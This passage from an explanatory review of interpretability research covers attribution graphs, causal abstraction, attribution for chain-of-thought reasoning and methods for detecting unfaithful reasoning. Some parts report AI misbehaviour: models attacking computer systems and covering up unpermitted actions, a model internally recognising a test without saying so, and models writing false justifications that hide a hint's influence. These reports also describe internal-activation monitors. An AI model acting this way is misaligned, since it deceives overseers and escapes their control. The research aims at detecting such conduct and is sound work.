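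A single case gives more direct evidence. The MIT software licence contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" after "and/or". In the per-layer graph, one group of features promotes forms of "sell" and another promotes present-tense verbs in general. The second group was active in 11 of 20 new prompts that listed present-tense verbs and in none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing that group changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

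The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these verb features. Its graph linked "sell" mostly to features for individual tokens in the first two layers, as though the model had memorised the passage. The per-layer graph suggests instead that the model relies heavily on general grammar and adds a correction from memory.

The intervention changed the model's own predictions, which is good evidence that something in the model represents verb form and affects the answer. It doesn't confirm the rest of the per-layer account. The researchers acknowledge that the model might instead use a lookup table here, and that the per-layer transcoder might introduce intermediate steps the model doesn't take.

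### Is a wrong mechanism a problem if the predictions are right?

In an online discussion of the work, one reader asked for an input on which the toy network and its transcoder give different outputs, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. The reader thought an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. One of the researchers replied that two models could have different circuits and still give the same output on every input. For example, both could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school.

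The toy network comes close to this situation. Consider an idealised shortcut that computes i as the sum of four features,

ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3)

with one feature for each choice of signs. It gives the same i as the network for every input between −1 and 1, not only for the 16 combinations in the training data. The two differ only outside that range. With a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, for example, the network outputs 1 and the shortcut outputs 0. The transcoder that the researchers trained has different weights, so it may diverge sooner.

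The disagreement is partly about which predictions matter. Within that range, the shortcut is safe for someone who will only change the input, but anyone who wants to suppress an intermediate step needs to know that the step exists, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer as soon as e is set to 0. Some questions are about the intermediate steps themselves, such as whether a model calculates an answer or remembers it.

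Another reader suggested that a cross-layer transcoder could be faithful with a single layer of features, since one MLP can compute the whole expression. The researcher replied that the real circuit has two steps, and that the transcoder is meant to show how the model solved the task, not just match its outputs. The same reader found the licence example unconvincing because the transcoder might just have missed one feature. The researcher answered that the example was meant to show exactly this, since the penalty encourages transcoders to miss features in the middle layers. But ordinary training error could equally explain a single missing feature, so showing a systematic bias would take many such cases.

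### Testing a graph in the original model

An attribution graph always matches the replacement model it is calculated from, so informative tests must use the original model. *DifFRACT* reports such a test on FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that generates images from text. The researchers took 86 attribution graphs, each explaining one feature, and selected the 30 most influential features in each graph. They removed these features from the original model one at a time, by subtracting each feature's contribution to the MLP output at its position, and measured how much the other 29 changed.

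This gives 30 · 29 = 870 ordered pairs per graph. For each pair, they compared the size of the change with the total strength of the paths from the first feature to the second. The table gives the rank correlations and the share of the explained feature's input that comes from features in its graph. Most of the rest comes from errors, the original input and discarded edges.

| Location of the explained feature | Graphs | Share due to features | Average correlation | Range |
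|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 51 | 46% | 0.68 | 0.35 to 0.90 |
| Text | 35 | 84% | 0.55 | 0.32 to 0.73 |

The average for images is close to the 0.72 that Ameisen and colleagues reported for a language model in a similar test. The graphs for text features are more complete, but they predict the effects of removal less well. So a graph can account for most of a feature's input without being a better guide to the original model.

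The test is limited in three ways. It compares the sizes of effects but not their signs, so it would not detect a feature suppressing another that it was supposed to promote. The graphs came from the paper's case studies, not a random sample. The test also covers only features already in the graph, so it can't directly reveal a step that the transcoder has no feature for, which is the main concern with cross-layer transcoders.

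A second experiment shows why a successful intervention can be weak evidence for a graph. When asked for a white stop sign, FLUX often draws a red one. Across eight similar prompts, suppressing a "red" feature and three related features chosen from its graph produced the requested colour in 82.1% of images. When the three extra features were chosen because they tend to be active together with "red", the rate was 76.7%, which is not a statistically significant difference. The choice based on the graph did ruin the object less often, in 13.8% of images against 21.7%.

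In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used similar interventions to test for an intermediate step in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". As in the banana example, masking words could not show whether the model first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. The graph contained "Texas" features between "Dallas" and "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

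If Haiku had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state should have made no difference. So the model uses the intermediate step, although Lindsey and colleagues found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside it. They also used a cross-layer transcoder, so that design doesn't always hide intermediate steps.

Only some effects of such an intervention count as evidence. The researchers hold activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so the effects on features before that layer agree with the graph automatically. Effects on later features do test the graph, which may omit mechanisms the model uses or include indirect paths that do not exist in the model. Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's final output, where agreement is not automatic.

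### Many circuits for the same behaviour

Even perfect results on such tests may not single out one mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough for the researchers to list very many possible explanations. One network computed XOR using two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They first ran every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, on its own and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates such as AND and OR.

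A neuron's activations can often support several interpretations. Suppose a neuron computes A + B, where both inputs are 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron represents "A or B" if anything above 0.5 counts as true, and "A and B" if the threshold is 1.5. An interpretation also has to fit the neurons that come later, which rules out some possibilities. But the circuits still had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

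The opposite approach starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. It draws on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a more detailed one. The basic requirement is that changing a variable in the simple model has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the detailed one. For example, XOR can be computed in these steps:

u = A or B

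w = A and B

output = u and not w

For the input (1, 1), both u and w are 1, so the output is 0. For (0, 1), w is 0. If we run the algorithm on (1, 1) but use the value of w from (0, 1), it outputs 1. An interchange intervention makes the same swap in the network by copying the activations of the neurons assigned to w from a run on (0, 1) into a run on (1, 1). The network should then output 1 as well. Interchange accuracy is the proportion of such swaps on which the algorithm and the network give the same output.

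Interchange accuracy is a stricter test than comparing answers, because the explanation has to predict what happens when someone changes an intermediate value. Méloux and colleagues nevertheless found 159 ways to match two candidate algorithms to the XOR network with perfect interchange accuracy. Both algorithms passed, although they describe different steps.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid match in the algorithm-first search, and none did in the circuit-first search. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

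Some of these explanations differ only in which neurons they assign to the same algorithm, so the totals overstate the number of distinct mechanisms. XOR also has only four basic inputs, which makes it harder to distinguish explanations by testing them. The experiments did not include transformers, but Méloux and colleagues also found the problem in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, with 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why.

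Interchange interventions test only the variables in an explanation. The shortcut from a, b, c and d to i has no intermediate variables, so there is nothing to swap and it passes the test. Full causal abstraction is stricter. As Méloux and colleagues describe it, the simple model must account for all the states of the network, and any omitted component needs a causal justification. The shortcut would fail because it omits e, f, g and h, which affect the result.

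Meeting the full requirement is hard in a large model. Researchers can try only a sample of the possible swaps and have no systematic way to choose which algorithms to test. Swapped activations can also make the network use pathways that were inactive in the original run, so a successful swap may reveal something the model can do but normally doesn't. Researchers can't rely on choosing the smallest circuit to decide between explanations, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments.

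They suggest that some users may not need a unique explanation if the one they have predicts the model's behaviour and lets them control it. But two incompatible accounts of how a particular model reached a decision can't both be right, even if both pass every available test. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) propose treating explanations as statistical estimates with a stated uncertainty and testing them against specific alternatives. They point out that several popular methods produce convincing explanations even for networks with random weights, which have not learned anything.

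### How often graphs help, and a change of priorities

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the rate is hard to quantify, that their published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate reflects their judgement of how much they learned, not the share of graphs that are correct. A graph can be easy to understand and still omit or misrepresent a step.

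A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to obtain. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now prioritizes work that is likely to improve safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and it also studies models at other levels of abstraction.

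Lindsey also gives practical reasons. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may no longer be enough to catch problems. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigating such incidents often requires knowing what a model was representing internally when it acted. These are reasons to want answers sooner, but they don't imply that attribution graphs are generally wrong. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe it as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

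In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Lindsey reports that tools of this kind now form the basis of monitors at Anthropic but are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

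These descriptions are about what an activation contains, so they avoid some of the problems of transcoders. They don't explain how the model computed the activation or which distant tokens it combined. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues check their findings with independent methods.

Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the AI company Goodfire, is more optimistic about understanding mechanisms. It argues that most neurons in modern networks are understandable as they are, so researchers can study them directly instead of training a second model to approximate them. In one image model, changes to the architecture made 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret, up from almost none.

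If this holds for language models, it would remove the risk that a transcoder substitutes its own mechanism for the model's, but it would not make explanations unique. Méloux and colleagues worked directly with their networks' neurons, without a transcoder, and still found thousands of incompatible explanations.

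## What changes when a model reasons through its own generated text?

Most explanations so far have concerned a single output, but current models often write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Each token they write becomes part of the input for the next one. A sentence in the prompt may therefore affect the answer only because the model repeated it in its reasoning. Attribution scores computed for the answer can then be high for the repetition and low for the original sentence, which makes the original look irrelevant.

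### A fact that acts only through its copy

Suppose a long document says on one page that Mara's train leaves at 9:40, and on another that her walk to the station takes 30 minutes. A user asks when she has to leave home. The model writes "The train leaves at 9:40 and the walk takes 30 minutes" and then answers "9:10". Suppose also that it works out the answer only from the sentence it wrote.

The table gives invented probabilities that the model answers "9:10" when we hide the facts in the document. In one column we keep the model's original reasoning, and in the other the model writes new reasoning each time.

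| Facts visible in the document | Original reasoning | New reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | 0 |
| train time | 1 | 0 |
| walking time | 1 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | 0 | 1 |

With the original reasoning in place, hiding the facts in the document changes nothing, so both facts and their interaction score 0. With new reasoning, the interaction scores 1. Both columns are correct, but only the second includes the document's effect through the reasoning. The model combined the copies of the two facts in its reasoning, so masking "9:40" and "30 minutes" there instead of in the document would reveal that interaction.

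Even when the reasoning text is held fixed, a transformer can still use information from the document, because the vector at a reasoning token can carry information from the prompt that the written word doesn't show. A test with fixed text therefore measures the information passed along internally, but not how the words the model wrote would have changed.

### Five choices behind a score

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attributions for generated text have no fixed meaning until someone specifies five things, whose initials spell SCOPE:

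- The score is the quantity to explain, such as a token's logit or log-probability.
- The conditioning is whatever stays fixed, such as the reasoning written so far.
- The output is the token or passage to explain.
- The process is how the model generates text, for example one token at a time.
- The eligible features are the inputs that can receive attribution.

Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If attribution covers the generated words as well as the prompt, "Le chien est" gets most of the attribution for "noir", because it helps to predict what comes next. If attribution covers only the prompt, "black" gets most of it. Nguyen calls it the "self-attribution fallacy" to read the first result as evidence that the prompt didn't matter.

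Nguyen measured the effect with Integrated Gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open-weight model, using 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total absolute attribution, the question 25%, the general instructions 10% and formatting tokens 36%. Excluding the generated tokens from attribution also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, which had a correlation of only 0.63 with the original ranking. Explaining a token's log-probability instead of its logit changed the ranking even more, with a correlation of 0.57. The answers had at most 16 tokens, so these figures are weak evidence about long reasoning.

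Restricting attribution to the prompt does not recover indirect influence, though. In the train example, both facts still score 0 if the reasoning stays fixed and only the document is eligible for attribution. Nguyen recommends this kind of contract for tracing an invented fact in a summary to the source document, but it could miss a source passage that influenced the fact through an earlier sentence of the summary.

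Another contract explains the whole response, using the sum of the log-probabilities of all its tokens. Hiding the train time makes the copied sentence less likely, so the train time receives credit, and it would do so even if the answer had ignored that sentence.

A faithfulness test has to match the contract by changing only the eligible features, keeping the same things fixed and measuring the same score. If the contract is for explaining a given response, the test should measure how likely that response still is after the change, because generating a new response would test something else.

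Attribution can also be conditioned on decisions inside the model. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many MLPs. This selection can change abruptly along the path that Integrated Gradients follows, and the gradient does not reflect the jump. With 200 steps, the sum of the scores typically differed from the true change in the output by 47% of that change. When Nguyen kept the selection fixed, the typical error was 17%.

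The resulting rankings still beat random ones in 91% of deletion tests, so a large error in the sum does not make a ranking useless. Nguyen notes that the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues assumes completeness, so it does not cover scores with such errors. Those scores may still have the problem the theorem describes.

### Following the reasoning back to the prompt

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, introduce a method called FlashTrace that traces an answer back in several hops. The first hop explains the answer and divides the credit between prompt tokens and reasoning tokens. The next hop explains the reasoning tokens, each weighted by the credit it received. A prompt token's final score is

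w₀ + ρ₀w₁ + ρ₀ρ₁w₂ + …

where w₀, w₁ and w₂ are its scores in successive hops, and ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the shares that went to reasoning tokens. Suppose the train time in the document gets 0.02 in the first hop, the reasoning gets 0.9, and the train time gets 0.4 in the second hop. Its final score is 0.02 + 0.9 · 0.4 = 0.38.

Each hop uses the same measure of contribution as information flow routes, but applies it to a whole passage at once. This is possible because an attention head sends the same vector vⱼ from token j to every later position i, scaled by the attention weight αᵢⱼ:

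Σ αᵢⱼvⱼ = vⱼ · Σ αᵢⱼ, summed over all positions i in the passage

FlashTrace can therefore add up the attention weights first and multiply by the vector only once. On a 5,000-token passage, it took under 20 seconds, while the fastest alternative took over 38 minutes.

Pan and colleagues tested FlashTrace on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model. One task hides a chain of variable assignments in irrelevant text, with each variable taking its value from the one before. FlashTrace ranked 51% to 76% of the tokens in the relevant assignments in the top tenth of prompt tokens, and no other method exceeded 26%. Its lead was much smaller on simpler retrieval tasks, where other methods sometimes did better. The researchers used only examples the model had answered correctly, so the model probably needed the assignments. This is good evidence that FlashTrace finds relevant inputs, but it does not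 show which route the information took.

The evidence that the recursive hops help is weaker. On MorehopQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, Pan and colleagues removed prompt tokens in order of their attribution scores and measured the probability of the original reasoning and answer. FlashTrace scored 0.128 and information flow routes 0.146, where lower is better. But FlashTrace scored 0.127 without recursion, so recursion does not explain its lead. On a related measure that also depends on the sizes of the attribution scores, one recursive hop improved the result only from 0.209 to 0.205, though Pan and colleagues describe the improvement as significant. A much slower version that traced every reasoning token separately reached 0.116 on the first measure, so finer tracing may help somewhat.

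They also present a pilot, which used a single example according to the appendix. In it, longer reasoning received more of the attribution, reaching over 90%, and made the relevant prompt tokens harder to find.

### Adding up all the paths

Evidence can also spread through many reasoning tokens, none of which receives much credit alone. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, address this with VTRACE, a method for models that reason about images. It builds a table W of direct contributions from each token to every later one, rescaled so that the largest is 1. It then adds up the paths of every length:

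R = W + W² + W³ + … = (I − W)⁻¹ − I

The sum has finitely many terms because every path leads forward through the text. Suppose the train time contributes 0.1 directly to the answer and 0.5 to its copy, and the copy contributes 1 to the answer. The train time's total contribution to the answer is then 0.1 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.6.

In one image, the badge on an officer's cap was important evidence for the answer. The cap ranked 164th among 176 image patches by direct attribution, 51st when the researchers traced only the strongest path, and 2nd when they added up all the paths. VTRACE also masks the whole image, the whole text or both to decide how much of the total credit the image and the text should each receive.

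Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods, including FlashTrace, on six sets of visual questions, and VTRACE had the best deletion and insertion scores on all six. Both scores got worse without indirect paths. The average insertion score for image and text together fell from 0.610 to 0.470, and the deletion score, where lower is better, rose from 0.187 to 0.273.

These tests kept the generated response fixed and measured how changing parts of the input affected its likelihood. They support behavioural faithfulness for that contract, but do not show what the model would have written without the cap, or that it used the particular paths VTRACE found.

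Multiplying contributions along a path also assumes that the same information travels the whole way. If one reasoning token receives both the train time and the station's name, and the answer uses only the time, the station's name will still receive credit. Like the earlier tracing methods, VTRACE gives one score per input, so it doesn't measure joint effects.

Other methods build similar graphs. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) links each generated passage to the prompt and all earlier passages, and reports average gains in faithfulness of up to 40%. FlowTracer, from *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, traces paths through attention weights to decide which tokens to reward in training.

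*Tokengeist* (2026) applies recursion to agents, which may act on information from many turns earlier, by tracing each intermediate turn back through that turn's own context. On the agent benchmark TauBench, recursion raised the share of labelled source turns found by two attention-based methods from 18% to 87% on average. But it also raised this share from 39.8% to 76.5% for a method that compares the meaning of texts and uses nothing from inside the model. Finding the right sources therefore helps with checking an agent's work but is weak evidence of how the model works internally.

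### Removing sentences and asking which ones mattered

The reasoning is ordinary text, so researchers can also remove a sentence and measure the effect. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called AttriCoT, which removes one sentence or other unit at a time from the prompt or the reasoning and runs the model on the remaining text. Each run measures how the removal changes the log-probability of every later unit, so the number of runs grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

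AttriCoT then fits a sum with one coefficient for each earlier unit. If units are removed one at a time and there are no further constraints, each coefficient is how much the log-probability falls when that unit is missing.

To test the scores, Wei and colleagues removed the highest-ranked units, up to 20% of all units, and measured how much less likely the later text became. They compared AttriCoT with Thought Anchors, a similar method that measures changes in the probabilities of all possible tokens. They also asked the model that wrote the reasoning and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B to rank the units. The table shows the results on school mathematics problems, and higher numbers are better. For Thought Anchors and each model's rankings, it gives the better of two versions.

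| Model that wrote the reasoning | AttriCoT | Thought Anchors | Its own ranking | GPT-OSS ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Llama-8B | 231.0 | 195.6 | 107.3 | 135.8 |
| DS-Qwen-14B | 216.7 | 181.8 | 117.8 | 142.6 |
| DS-Qwen3-8B | 138.6 | 123.4 | 61.4 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 166.6 | 161.3 | 67.5 | 72.1 |

AttriCoT also did best on most of the other datasets. This is direct evidence of behavioural faithfulness under removal, but the test favours AttriCoT because it measures almost the same effects as AttriCoT's scores. Zhou and Shah found the same built-in advantage for single deletions.

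The models' own rankings predicted their behaviour much less well, and another model's rankings predicted it slightly to clearly better than their own did. On this test, the models showed no special insight into which sentences they had relied on. They may just be bad at ranking sentences, and without a random ranking for comparison, we can't tell whether their answers were better than chance. Ranking is also a narrow kind of self-explanation. A model could rank sentences badly and still describe its criteria well enough for a reader to predict its answers to new questions.

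AttriCoT gives each unit a single score, so it can't represent interactions. If the reasoning mentions the train time twice, both mentions may score 0, like the two passages that contain the same answer. Wei and colleagues added runs with two units missing, but this raised the result for DS-Llama-8B only from 231.0 to 232.4.

Removing a sentence from existing text also differs from letting the model continue without it. In the train example, removing the copied sentence just before "9:10" might make that answer much less likely. But if the model can write freely from that point, it may look up the two facts again and still answer "9:10". In that case, the existing text depends on the sentence, but the model can reach the answer without it. Wei and colleagues describe earlier work that measures the effect of letting the model continue by resampling the reasoning many times, which takes far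 more computation. Resampling helps predict what the model would write, whereas AttriCoT explains a response that a user has already seen.

Editing a sentence can give more specific evidence than removing it. Suppose we change "9:40" to "9:50" in the reasoning but not in the document. An answer of "9:20" shows that the model used the edited time, while "9:10" suggests that it used the original time from the document or had already computed its answer.

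A different approach is to explain each sentence as the model writes it, before it influences later text. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much the probability of the current reasoning step would fall if each region of an image were hidden, with the earlier text fixed. Its method, VSTREAM, learns one weight for each attention head from 2,000 examples in which the researchers hid regions and measured the effects.

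For Qwen3-VL-8B, VSTREAM scored 0.72 on how well its predictions matched the real effects, compared with 0.40 for a plain average of the attention weights and 0.71 for AttnLRP, which took about a hundred times as long as VSTREAM. Attention weights can therefore predict behaviour well after training on interventions, even when they explain it poorly by themselves. VSTREAM scores a region only by its effect on each step given the earlier text, so finding the region's full effect on the answer would still require tracing through those steps.

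### Comparing the written reasoning with internal evidence

A sentence in a model's reasoning may strongly affect the answer and still be a false account of how the model reached it. Wei and colleagues cite studies in which models given an incorrect hint wrote elaborate but false justifications. Such a justification may help produce the final answer without mentioning the hint that led to it. Removing sentences from the reasoning would show that the justification affects the answer, but only a test that includes the prompt could reveal the hint's influence.

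In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to detect such false accounts with circuit tracing. Tracing every token of a long text takes a lot of computation, so their method, CIE-Scorer, selects a few tokens in each sentence. These tend to be tokens that the model was uncertain about and whose replacement changes the sentence or what follows. CIE-Scorer builds an attribution graph for each sentence from these tokens, and a neural network compresses each graph into a vector.

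These vectors form the points of an internal graph of the whole reasoning. A second graph, meant to represent the written reasoning, uses the model's average activations at each sentence. Both graphs link consecutive sentences and sentences with similar vectors. The unfaithfulness score is the distance between the two graphs.

CIE-Scorer correctly classified 69% to 78% of the reasoning texts that Llama-3.1-8B wrote about four types of problem. A language model that judged only the written text classified 53% to 74% correctly. CIE-Scorer also used about half as much memory as an earlier circuit-based method.

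These results are evidence that internal signals help predict the labels. But the labels come from people who looked for signs such as after-the-fact justification and had no record of the model's real computation, so agreement with them is closer to a test of plausibility than of mechanistic faithfulness. Shen and colleagues also trained the distance to be small for texts labelled faithful and large for the others, so a large distance is not independent evidence of a mismatch. And because the "written" graph consists of activations, the method actually compares two descriptions of the model's internal state.

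One finding is harder to attribute to the training. Reasoning that justified an answer after the fact differed mainly in the content of the sentences' vectors, with a correlation of 0.58, against 0.22 for the links between sentences. For reasoning whose steps did not support one another, the links had the stronger correlation, at 0.61 against 0.24. The training labels described in the paper distinguish only faithful from unfaithful texts, so the method seems to have picked up a difference between these two types of reasoning without being trained to. Testing whether that difference reflects how the model reached its answers would require intervening on the features in the graphs.
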